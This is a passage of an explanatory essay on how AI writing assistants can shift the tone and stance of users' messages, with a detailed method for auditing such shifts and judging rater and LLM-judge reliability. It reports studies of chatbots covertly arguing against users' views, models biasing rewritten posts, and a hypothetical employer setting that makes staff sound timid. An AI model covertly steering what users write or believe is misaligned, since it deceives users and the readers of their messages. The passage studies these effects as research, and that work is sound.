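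For tone, the equivalent would be a writer who sees "I'm so sorry to bother you" and asks whether the phrase is all right, instead of whether they need to apologise. Most people would accept it. However, nobody has run this experiment with apologies, and the fake news result may not carry over, because agreeing that you are a nuisance to your manager is different from agreeing that fake news exists.

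### Do small influences add up?

*Manipulation and the AI Act* argues for taking small harms seriously. One evening of unwanted scrolling keeps someone from doing a load of laundry, but the same habit can take up years. A single apology added by a writing assistant may likewise do little harm by itself but more when repeated.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide the best evidence against this worry in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 US voters a working chatbot and paid them to use it regularly. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with people moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

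One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade. In the covert group, 40% of people never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But this explains only part of the difference. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, its average effect on the others was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.057, which is still a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot also mentioned the subject only in passing, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign that its effect was growing.

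Every message has a tone that a writing assistant can change. Ana might accept hundreds of suggested apologies in eight weeks, while the average person in the covert group discussed basic income two or three times. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a writing assistant affects its user, but better evidence against assuming that an effect from a ten-minute experiment will keep growing for months.

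Influence could also build up between people. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled a network in which an AI rewrites everything that people post, and everyone adjusts their opinion after reading their neighbours' posts. In the simplest version, where people are equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the long-run change in average opinion is larger than the AI's first push by a factor of

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

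λ is the weight that people keep on their original opinion, and *m* is how much of an opinion survives each rewrite. If λ is 0.3 and *m* is 0.9, the factor is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9, so the network nearly doubles the AI's bias. If people are more stubborn and λ is 0.7, the factor falls to 0.4. In simulations that used real social networks and the measured biases of Gemma 3 12B, the change was up to 8.9 times the initial change.

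Tone might spread similarly, as colleagues copy the apologies they receive and new staff learn that this is how people write to managers. But the model depends on people continuing to adjust to what they read, and the chatbot experiment suggests that they may hardly adjust at all.

### Didn't the sender agree to it?

Ana asked the assistant to polish her email, read the result and sent it. She could see the apologies and could have deleted them. Carroll and colleagues hold that influence is persuasion when the person is aware of it and assents to it. By that standard, Ana's approval seems to make the change of tone persuasion rather than manipulation. It would also be patronising to treat her as a victim whenever she prefers the assistant's wording to her own.

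A writer who approves a text hasn't necessarily approved the assistant's influence on it. The writers in Bhat and colleagues' study felt in full control because they could reject or change anything. One said, "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". But they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them, and being sure they could always change the text probably made them more relaxed about accepting it.

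A user who checks the tone of each message can still miss a pattern across many. Ana can see "so sorry to bother you" in today's email, but nothing on her screen shows that the assistant has put something like it in 80 of her last 100 emails to Joel, and in only ten of the last 100 that her colleague Tom sent him. That pattern could change Joel's opinion of her. Her approval covers only what she could reasonably notice. If somebody showed her those figures and she still kept the assistant on, the objection would succeed.

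This reply is weaker for rewriting than for autocomplete, which Bhat and colleagues studied, because someone who asks for a rewrite has already decided what to say and can compare the two versions. Some of Bhat's interviewees also noticed the bias and argued against it. Even if Ana's consent is incomplete, manipulation still requires someone's intent or at least recklessness. Incomplete consent means only that the employer in the second case can't defend its hidden setting by pointing out that she pressed "send".

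Joel hasn't agreed to let an assistant reword Ana's messages, but he had no say in her wording before she used one either. People have long asked colleagues to check whether an email sounds rude. His lack of consent becomes a problem if the new wording leads him to believe something false about Ana that she didn't mean to convey.

### The EU AI Act and the developers' own rules

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban applies only to AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission's guidelines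 exclude lawful persuasion from the ban.

A slightly more deferential email doesn't meet several of these conditions. Joel still has the facts about the supplier, and his thinking Ana is a little nervous is unlikely to cause significant harm. A side effect of training would also be hard to call "purposefully" manipulative. Franklin and colleagues, who wrote before the EU had settled the final text, thought this word was meant to distinguish systems that manipulate people from those that do so incidentally. The employer's hidden setting meets more of the conditions, but somebody would have to show that it had seriously harmed an employee, for example by causing them to lose their job. An attacker who used AI to wreck a working relationship might fall under the ban, though laws against tampering with other people's messages would probably be easier to apply.

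Other EU rules don't fill the gap. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models and the Digital Services Act's duties for large platforms, and concluded that it is still legal for a model to bias what users write. If this applies to opinions about abortion, it surely also applies to how apologetic a message sounds. The AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, but exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. It is an open question whether making a confident email timid alters its "semantics", the term the Act uses.

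The developers' own rules address Ana's problem more directly. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Under the spec, a user's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what that person values. If Ana asks for a clearer email and gets a humbler one, the model has not been faithful to her intent, but it hasn't necessarily manipulated her. A 2025 version of the spec barred models from steering users to serve the model's own agenda, and a habit left over from training hardly counts as one.

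In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Two unrequested apologies seem too liberal. The constitution's rule on manipulation is stricter, and covers influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses someone's rational agency. A small change of tone wouldn't normally break that rule. The employer's hidden setting might, because the constitution lets businesses restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against those users' interests.

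## How would one audit an assistant for tone?

A tone audit is a repeatable test of whether an assistant shifts the tone of messages, how far, and for whom. An employer might run one before giving staff a writing tool, or a developer before releasing an update. No one seems to have published an audit of how an email or phone tool changes deference when it rewrites a message, but researchers have tried nearly all the steps separately, mostly in tests for political or social bias.

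A small team could run this version on any assistant that accepts text:

1. Collect about 800 short work messages that could plausibly go to either a manager or a colleague. Include close and distant relationships, and small and large requests.
2. Fix the wording of three instructions: correct only the grammar, polish the message, and make it more professional.
3. Give the assistant every message twice with each instruction, once saying that the recipient is the sender's manager and once saying colleague. Change nothing else, and start a new conversation each time.
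4. Have people edit some of the same messages under the same instructions, and make a neutral paraphrase of every message.
5. Ask readers who haven't seen the originals what each rewrite states and requests.
6. Score the originals, rewrites and controls for deference and other kinds of tone, without telling the scorers which is which.
7. Work out the average shift, the effect of changing the recipient's rank, and how much both vary between kinds of message.

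The team should choose its main measure before seeing any results, because with several scores and three instructions, at least one result will probably look interesting by chance.

### Messages and instructions

The auditor can use politeness theory to decide what the messages should cover. *PersonaMail* (2026), which describes an email-writing tool, matches factors that affect how people word messages to the theory's three terms. Status corresponds to power, familiarity to social distance, and the purpose and emotional intent of the message to the size of the imposition. The auditor should also include blunt, ordinary and polite originals, because assistants tend to change blunt messages most. Two levels of social distance, two of imposition and three of bluntness make 12 kinds of message, and 66 of each makes 792 messages. The messages don't need to vary by power because the instruction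 specifies rank.

The best messages to test are real ones whose writers have consented to their use. The Enron emails are a public alternative, and *EnronSR* (Shay, Davidson and Grinberg, 2024) found outdated language in no more than 7% of a sample of the replies. But the models may have seen these emails in training, so newer messages are safer.

Chen and Chen have published prompts that an auditor could reuse. Their grammar request is "Fix only the grammar, spelling and punctuation of this message", followed by an instruction to change nothing else. If Ana's email comes back with an extra apology, the assistant has made a change she didn't ask for. "Rewrite this message so it sounds more professional" invites a change of tone, so the auditor can see what the assistant changes to make a message sound professional. If the product has buttons instead of a text box, the auditor should use the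 buttons.

"Polish" is the most informative of the three because it leaves the goal open, and models' defaults can differ considerably. Zhao and Hawkins had models choose feedback from a fixed list. When no goal was stated, GPT-4o's choices correlated at 0.99 with those it made when told to be informative, while Llama 3.3 70B's were closest to those it made when told to be both informative and kind.

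### Why change only the recipient's rank?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant is more deferential when Ana writes to her manager. If the auditor has the assistant polish her real emails to managers and colleagues and then compares the shifts in deference, the answer could be wrong even if the scoring is perfect.

Here are invented scores for four messages, where 1 means that the sender doesn't seem deferential at all and 7 means extremely deferential.

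| Message | Original | Rewrite for a manager | Rewrite for a colleague | Effect of rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase a late decision | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | +0.4 |
| Point out a mistake | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | +0.4 |
| Ask for comments on a draft | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 | +0.2 |
| Ask to move a meeting | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 | +0.6 |

Ana actually sent the first two emails to colleagues and the last two to Joel, her manager. The assistant raised deference by an average of 1.9 points in the emails to colleagues and 0.9 in those to Joel. Ana is blunter with colleagues, so those emails had further to move. When the same message is run through the assistant once for a colleague and once for a manager, the manager's version is more deferential every time, by an average of 0.4 points. An auditor who looked only at the emails as sent would wrongly conclude that the assistant adds less deference for managers.

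In symbols, let *O* be the original's score, *M* the score of the rewrite for a manager and *C* the score of the rewrite for a colleague. For message *i*, the difference between the two shifts is

$$D_i = (M_i - O_i) - (C_i - O_i) = M_i - C_i$$

The original's score cancels out, as does the influence of its topic, length and bluntness, because these are the same in both versions. Any difference between the two versions must come from the stated rank or from random variation in the assistant's output.

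To judge whether that difference is excessive, the auditor should also give the human editors both versions of the instruction, but never both to the same editor for the same message. If the editors' versions are 0.3 points more deferential when the recipient is a manager, the assistant's 0.4-point difference is much less worrying than if the editors showed no difference.

### Swaps that change too much

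A swap is useful only if it changes a single fact. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) tested how signs of identity on matched résumés affect models' hiring decisions. In one part of the experiment, models set salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for male versions than for female ones. But descriptive words in the résumés also affected the salaries, so names alone couldn't explain the gap. In a tone audit, describing the recipient as "my manager, who is very busy" would cause the same problem, because an extra apology might be a response to the busyness rather than to the manager's rank.

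Swapping the sender's name is harder than swapping rank. Replacing "Ana Reyes" with "Andrew Clarke" changes the apparent ethnicity as well as the gender, so "Andrés Reyes" is a better match. Testing several pairs of names is better than testing only one.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test for hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model suggested attributes that might affect a decision and wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without. Another model discarded attributes whose two versions differed in other ways, though some odd cases still got through, such as an applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. The tests found effects that nobody would see by reading a few decisions, such as Claude Sonnet 4 approving loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application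 mentioned a minority religion.

The software also tested gender by changing pronouns or first names, or by adding phrases such as "male Director". Arcuschin and colleagues reported these separately because they might measure different things. Likewise, an assistant could ignore the words "my manager" but respond to "Managing Director" under Joel's name.

People should check a sample of the swaps. Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 write softened and direct versions of users' instructions, then showed human raters 60 of these alongside the originals. The majority judged that 57 of them still asked for the same thing. An auditor can also add a swap that should have no effect, such as replacing "my colleague in Leeds" with "my colleague in York". If that swap also seems to change deference by 0.4 points, the apparent effect of rank is probably noise.

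### Controls

Even a perfect swap can't show whether the overall shift is unusual. For that, the auditor needs the human edits and the neutral paraphrase.

Suppose an assistant's polishing raises deference by 0.9 points on average, while colleagues polishing the same messages raise it by 0.6. Suppose also that translating the messages into German and back, which Chen and Chen used as their neutral paraphrase, raises it by 0.1. Ordinary rewording would then account for little of the assistant's shift. Helpful colleagues would have made most of the shift anyway, and the remaining 0.3 points are specific to the assistant.

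The comparison is fair only if people and software start from the same text and information. Abdulhai and colleagues gave models the same drafts and expert comments as the students, who wrote before ChatGPT existed. An auditor today would have to check that the human editors weren't using an assistant. Human edits also aren't necessarily the right standard, since editors at a company where everybody grovels to managers will add apologies.

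### Content and scoring

The content check described earlier works here too, with readers who see only the rewrite. Although the audit is about tone, the auditor should also report how often rewrites fail this check, and calculate the tone shift both with and without the failures. Suppose the assistant drops Ana's deadline in 10% of rewrites for a manager and 4% of those for a colleague. Dropping a deadline is a way of deferring to the recipient, so discarding the failures would remove some of the most deferential rewrites, and more of them from the messages to the manager.

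Refusals raise the same problem. Llama-3.1-8B declined to polish 7.5% of the comments in Chen and Chen's toxicity test, nearly all of them at the hostile end. The reader recovered 42% of the original toxicity signal when Chen and Chen excluded the refused comments, but only 31% when they treated each refusal as the message the recipient received.

The auditor should measure tone with human readers and at least one count of linguistic markers. If the budget is tight, the auditor should also use an LLM judge, a language model that rates texts in place of people. Every scorer should get the same information about the recipient. Readers who know that one version is for a manager may consider its apology normal and score it as less deferential than the same apology to a colleague.

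A test of whether an assistant follows instructions can't replace this. *WRAVAL* (2026) has a model compare the original with the rewrite and rate from 1 to 3 how well the assistant carried out a request such as "professional" or "proofread". A rewrite could get the top score for professionalism and still make Ana seem afraid of Joel.

### How many messages does an audit need?

The standard formula for paired measurements is

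$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations of the paired differences. The two *z* values come from the normal distribution. A 5% risk of a false alarm gives 1.96, and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *d* (the test's power) gives 0.84. To detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the auditor needs

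$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.1^2} = \frac{7.84}{0.01} = 784$$

If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 points on the seven-point scale, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is 0.12 points, which is too small to notice in one email. An employer who cares only about shifts of 0.3 standard deviations or more could use about 90 pairs.

Some facts can't be swapped. An auditor who wants to know whether the assistant shifts tone more for people writing in a second language has to compare different people's messages. The uncertainty of both groups' averages then counts, which doubles the number needed in each group:

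| Question | What the auditor compares | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does polishing change deference? | Each original with its rewrite | 784 |
| Does the recipient's rank matter? | Two rewrites of each message | 784 |
| Is the shift different for second-language writers? | The average shift in two separate groups | 1,568 in each group |

The last comparison takes 3,136 pairs in total, four times as many as a swap, which is a practical reason to swap a fact whenever possible. With only 66 pairs for one kind of message, the smallest shift that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 / √66, or about 0.34 standard deviations.

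The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If each employee contributes 20 messages and the shifts in one person's messages have a correlation of just 0.05, the auditor needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many pairs, or about 1,530.

Rerunning the assistant on the same message reduces noise but does not replace testing new messages. Suppose half the variance in the paired differences comes from randomness in the output. Averaging five runs of each version cuts that half to a tenth of the original total, so the total variance falls to 0.6 of the original and about 470 messages are enough to detect the same shift.

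### Testing many attributes

An auditor will also want to swap attributes other than rank, such as age, gender, job title and nationality. But if ten swaps have no effect and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Arcuschin and colleagues used the simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of tests:

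$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha}{k} = \frac{0.05}{10} = 0.005$$

The first *z* value then rises from 1.96 to 2.81, and the number of pairs from 784 to about 1,330. Testing ten attributes therefore requires about 70% more messages than testing one, and the auditor can use the same messages for all ten.

To save money, Arcuschin and colleagues tested attributes in stages, starting with a small batch of applications and doubling it each time. At each stage they dropped attributes that had almost no chance of reaching significance, and they could stop early when the evidence was very strong. This cut model calls by about a third. Checking results repeatedly and stopping when they look good produces extra false alarms, so their rules demanded much stronger evidence at the early stages.

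### An audit of how models rewrite opinions

The closest example of a full audit concerns political opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested how nine models rewrite people's posts, then examined a feature on the social network X.

The researchers used texts that people had labelled as for or against something. The models turned single-sentence arguments into posts and improved existing Twitter posts, covering 13 topics. For each text, the researchers worded the request three ways and collected five answers to each wording, giving 15 rewrites per model. Five classifiers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and their combined result matched the human label for 87% of the Twitter posts.

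The bias in a rewrite is its score minus the original's. Tsirtsis and colleagues then fitted a model that amounts to

$$\text{bias} = \text{average} + \text{original stance} + \text{text} + \text{wording of the request} + \text{noise}$$

The terms for the text and the wording prevent 15 rewrites of one post from counting as 15 independent pieces of evidence. A tone audit could use the same model but score deference instead of stance and add a term for the recipient's rank.

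The study added political viewpoints to the instructions to see whether the scores responded. As the added viewpoint became more conservative, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed. A tone auditor could run a similar check by telling the assistant to grovel, and reject the deference score if it doesn't rise.

They also asked each model for its own statement on every topic. These statements correlated at only 0.41 with the bias in the model's rewrites. On atheism, the models wrote favourable statements but tended to make other people's posts less favourable. An auditor therefore can't use the emails an assistant writes by itself to learn how it will change Ana's emails.

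### Tracing a bias to one instruction

X's "Explain this post" feature uses the model Grok to add context to a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues inserted 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, one at a time, into the instructions that X had published for the feature. They ran each post five times, and Grok returned three claims per run, for a total of 1,170 claims. They used GPT-5.4 to classify each claim as favouring abortion, opposing it or neutral.

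For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the position and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

This gap alone doesn't prove that Grok was biased, because the two sets of posts were different. Perhaps the pro-life posts made claims that were easier to support with facts. The next test avoids that problem by keeping the posts the same. X's instructions contained four guidelines for a good answer, and the researchers removed them one at a time. One guideline was to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid of unpopular opinions.) Including it increased the gap by 20 points (interval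 11 to 28). Without it, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

This is strong evidence that the guideline caused most of the gap, because the researchers made the swap in the company's instructions instead of the user's message. It is weaker evidence about what people see on X today. The posts were from 2016 and covered one topic, and the researchers sent the published instructions to Grok through its developer interface instead of pressing the button on X.

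The method should also work well for tone. If an employer's assistant made staff sound apologetic, an auditor could delete the employer's instructions line by line and rerun the same emails. This could show whether the apologetic tone comes from a hidden company setting or from the model's training, but only if the auditor can see the instructions.

### Simulating what happens after many edits

Tsirtsis and colleagues ran their network simulation on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. Gemma 3 12B edited all the posts of some randomly chosen users, and opinions then spread for 100 rounds.

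On abortion, users were slightly opposed on average at the start and stayed that way when nobody used the model. The more people used it, the more favourable the average became. The 8.9-fold change mentioned earlier came from a version in which 60% of users had the model, and is the largest ratio from many combinations of settings. The effect was strongest when opinion began almost evenly divided.

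All of this concerns stance, and the simulation would be the hardest part to adapt to deference. An auditor could measure how many apologies an assistant adds to Ana's emails, but the simulation also requires an estimate of how much more apologetic Joel becomes after reading them, which nobody has measured. Deference also depends on the recipient, so Joel might copy Ana's apologies when writing to his own manager but never apologise to Ana. Scoring would take extra work too. Tsirtsis and colleagues could train their classifiers on thousands of texts labelled for or against, but the Stanford corpus is rated for politeness, so an auditor would have to collect ratings of deference.

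### Testing a tool inside a phone or email account

An assistant in an email account has access to more than the message and the instruction. Shay and colleagues faced this problem when they audited Gmail's Smart Reply in May 2022. They created an account for each of 150 Enron employees, sent the accounts over 20,000 of the original emails in order, and recorded Gmail's suggested replies.

First, they checked what else might affect the suggestions. The gap between messages (two seconds or a minute), the time of day and the sending account made no difference. The recipient's email history did matter, so they concentrated on the 150 employees whose full message histories are in the Enron collection. But they sent only a sample of those messages, and acknowledge that personalisation may still have affected the suggestions. They also couldn't rule out that Google was testing different versions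 of the feature on different accounts.

For emails that had both a Gmail suggested reply and a real employee's reply, 81% of the suggestions were positive, and the employees' replies were negative about twice as often as the suggestions. The suggestions were also slightly closer in meaning to what employees wrote to superiors (a similarity of 0.29) than to what they wrote to subordinates (0.24) or peers (0.23). Shay and colleagues infer that the suggestions may make a sender seem a little lower in status. Similarity of meaning is weak evidence for this, because people may simply send their managers more short acknowledgements, which is what Smart Reply offers. If status were the whole explanation, the similarity for peers should also have fallen between the other two.

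The closest thing to a phone audit tested summaries rather than rewriting. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) examined the model that runs on Apple's devices and shortens messages and notifications. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the researchers wrote four versions of each of 200 news stories, changing the main character's ethnicity, and had the model summarise every version ten times. The summaries mentioned the ethnicity of white characters 53% of the time and that of Asian characters 89% of the time.

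The same audit found that summaries of BBC headlines kept women's first names 80% of the time and men's 69%, and that men more often appeared by surname alone, which can suggest higher status. This is close to a finding about deference, but real headlines have the same problem as Ana's emails. Unless the researchers put male and female names into the same headlines, the men may have appeared by surname more often because they were more famous.

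AI Forensics reached the model through a custom app built with Apple's developer tools, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial, gender biases if the query is vague*. Using an app like this makes it practical to run thousands of tests. But a company may give its own features extra instructions, so the auditor should also run some of the messages through the built-in feature and check that the results agree.

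Newer tools make the account's history even more important. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Gains Smarter Writing Tools in iOS 27* (2026) reports that Apple's assistant now adapts to how a user normally writes to each contact. Microsoft's Outlook has a feature that learns from a user's sent mail. In *Sound Like Me*, Edelman and Ngwe found that people struggled to tell the feature's messages from human ones and preferred to receive its rewrites, but the study didn't test whether the feature made senders more deferential.

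With a tool like this, telling the assistant that Joel is a colleague won't work as a swap if two years of emails show that he is Ana's manager. The auditor has to swap the email history instead, for example by setting up two accounts with the same contacts and sent mail, except that the emails to Joel are apologetic in one and relaxed in the other. The auditor then asks for help with the same new message from each account. If the drafts differ, the tool is copying how Ana used to write to Joel. She might welcome that, or she might have been apologetic only because she was new to the job.

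## How far can the results of a tone audit be trusted?

Suppose an audit finds that an assistant makes work emails half a point more deferential on a seven-point scale. Different raters, or next month's version of the assistant, might have produced a different figure. Even if the figure is right, someone has to decide whether half a point is too much.

### Averaging out disagreement

Readers often disagree about tone. To check their LLM judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare original sentences with rewrites and say which of the two sounded more certain. Each person compared 20 of the 240 pairs, so each pair received about 11 ratings. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only about 0.25. The formula is

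$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where *D*ₒ is how much the raters disagreed and *D*ₑ is how much they would have disagreed by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0, so these raters had removed only a quarter of the disagreement expected by chance.

The judge nevertheless matched the group's ratings better than the average person did. Belem and colleagues compared each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's using Kendall's tau, which measures how often two sets of ratings put pairs of items in the same order. It runs from −1 (always the opposite order) to 1 (always the same). The average person scored 0.34 and the judge 0.47. Ignoring ties, that means the judge agreed with the group's order on about 74% of pairs and the average person on about 67%.

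Low agreement and a useful consensus are compatible because a single rating contains a lot of noise, much of which disappears in an average. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters when one rater has reliability *r*:

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad r_{10} = \frac{10 \times 0.25}{1 + 9 \times 0.25} = \frac{2.5}{3.25} \approx 0.77$$

If we treat alpha as the reliability of one rater, which is roughly right for numerical ratings, the average ratings from two separate panels of ten should correlate at about 0.77 on the same texts. Reaching 0.9 would take panels of 27. The judge outperformed one typical person, but Belem and colleagues didn't test it against a fresh panel.

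An auditor who only wants the average shift in tone gets a more precise estimate by rating many messages once than by rating a few messages many times. Suppose the budget covers 800 ratings of how much the tone changed, each with a reliability of 0.25. Rating 800 messages once each gives an average almost twice as precise as rating 80 messages ten times each, because the larger sample also averages out more of the differences between messages. Ten raters per message are worth paying for when the auditor wants to identify which individual rewrites went wrong.

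The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it can't correct for a bias they share. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), 506 people in the United States rated the politeness of 3,718 work emails, based on the Enron collection, as if a colleague had sent them. Alpha was 0.43. On the five-point scale, people aged 50 to 54 rated the same email about 0.3 points more polite than people aged 18 to 25, and people with a degree rated it about 0.14 points less polite than people who had only finished high school. Averaging ratings from a thousand young graduates would therefore give a very reliable score that might still differ from Joel's opinion.

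Part of this problem goes away if the same people rate both the original and the rewrite, since someone who finds every email polite will inflate both scores equally. A problem remains if groups of raters react differently to the change itself, for example if older managers like an added apology and younger ones find it odd. The auditor can check for this by calculating the shift separately for each group.

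People checking whether a rewrite keeps the original content can also disagree. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, had language models play Werewolf, a hidden-role party game, and rewrote what the players said to be blunter or more polite. Two of the researchers sorted 52 of the utterances into four politeness strategies and agreed on 43. They would have agreed on about a quarter by chance, so kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they judged whether each rewrite had kept the original meaning, kappa was 0.14, because one of them saw far more losses of meaning than the other. "Is the meaning the same?" is probably too vague a question. Readers are more likely to agree on what Ana asks for and by when.

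### Can a language model replace the raters?

LLM judges are cheap enough to rate every message in an audit, but a judge that works for one task may fail at another. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests a judge by repeatedly drawing a random sample of texts with three human ratings each, replacing one of the three with the judge's rating, and measuring how agreement changes. By default, the judge passes if the evidence shows that disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha, grows by no more than 10%. For the politeness of emails, alpha is 0.43, so disagreement is 0.57 and may rise to 0.627. Alpha therefore has to stay above about 0.37.

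About 100 texts are often enough for this test. Omar and colleagues ran it on 18 models and 20 datasets, and the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. When each judge used its best prompt, the pass rate rose to 47%. An auditor who tries several prompts should confirm the best one on new messages, since it may have passed by luck.

Judges are also much better at spotting a clear difference than at recognising that there is none. Belem and colleagues gave theirs sentences that other models had edited to be more certain, less certain or equally certain, with 100 pairs of each type. They showed each pair twice, once in each order.

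| Edited version | Judged more certain | Judged less certain | Judged a tie | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More certain | 91 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Less certain | 0 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Equally certain | 9 | 4 | 62 | 25 |

The judge reported a difference in 13 of the 100 pairs that were meant to be equal. People found these pairs hard too. An audit of light edits will contain many such cases, so the auditor should include some pairs meant to be equal and report how often the judge finds a difference. The judge should also see the texts side by side. When Belem and colleagues had a smaller model score each text separately, it often gave identical scores to sentences that differed by a word such as "strongly".

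Even a fairly accurate judge can lead to the wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, more often by missing real effects than by finding false ones. The error rate approached 70% for results close to the threshold of statistical significance. A researcher who chose among models and a few reworded prompts could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. These models are now old, but an auditor with a stake in the outcome is still free to choose among models and prompts in the same way.

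Fixing the judge and its prompt in advance removes that freedom. Human ratings guard against honest mistakes. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and LLM labels without a statistical correction. However, an audit with 100 pairs can reliably detect only shifts of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. A sensible compromise is to have the judge rate everything and people rate a random sample, and to treat a small shift as provisional if only the judge finds it.

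### Judges with the same taste as the assistant

An AI judge might score text that resembles its own too generously. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), an experiment described by Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, models chose résumés they had written over equivalent human ones 67% to 82% of the time. Some of that preference could be justified if the models' versions were better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore recommends comparing a judge's scores for its own text with independent judgments of the same text, and counting only the excess as bias.

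Hiding which model wrote a text does little to stop AI judges from favouring their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and concealing the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. The bias seems to come from style, because it disappeared in a blind test where there was no prose to recognise. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list. When the judges weren't told which model had picked each set, they no longer favoured their own.

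Judges from different companies can share the same bias, so using several of them helps only if their preferences differ. Pagan and colleagues had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine of those models score them. The nine agreed substantially on which model had written the best letter for each candidate, with an average rank correlation of 0.63, and they often rewarded the same features of style.

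All these experiments concern quality, and nobody seems to have tested whether judges misread deference in text like their own. It is easy to see how they might. A judge that writes "I'd be grateful if you could" by habit may treat the phrase as neutral. Suppose it scores everything the assistant writes 0.3 points too low for deference:

| | True score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's original | 3.0 | 3.0 |
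| Rewrite for a manager | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Rewrite for a colleague | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Shift for a manager | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| Effect of the recipient's rank | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The judge's bias makes the shift from original to rewrite look too small, because it affects only the score of the assistant's text. The measured effect of the recipient's rank is still correct, because the bias is the same in the rewrites for both ranks and cancels out when they are compared. Changing a fact about the recipient and comparing the rewrites is therefore a safer test than measuring the overall shift, as long as the judge's bias doesn't itself depend on rank.

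Auditors should at least avoid using a judge that is closely related to the assistant being audited. Chen and Chen used Qwen3-14B both to polish messages and to read them, so they based their main results for that reader on messages polished by Llama. Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to judge several companies' models, and GPT-5.4 nano, from the same family, had the lowest average rate of changed certainty. A different kind of classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order, which supports the comparisons within the family but is little evidence of whether the judge favoured the family as a whole.

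### Judging politeness across cultures

*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models, all now old, on Pei and Jurgens's emails. The models' politeness ratings were closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. Asking the models how polite a member of a particular group would find the email didn't reliably help, and it made GPT-4 worse at predicting Black participants' ratings.

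Other languages add to the problem. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites an evaluation of five LLM judges in 25 languages, where the average kappa was only about 0.3. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports especially weak agreement between judges on cultural sensitivity. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had five African communities rate how well AI-generated stories fitted their culture. No judge's scores correlated significantly with the amaXhosa representatives' ratings after a correction for multiple tests. None of the three measured politeness, but they suggest that a judge validated in English should be validated again in each other language.

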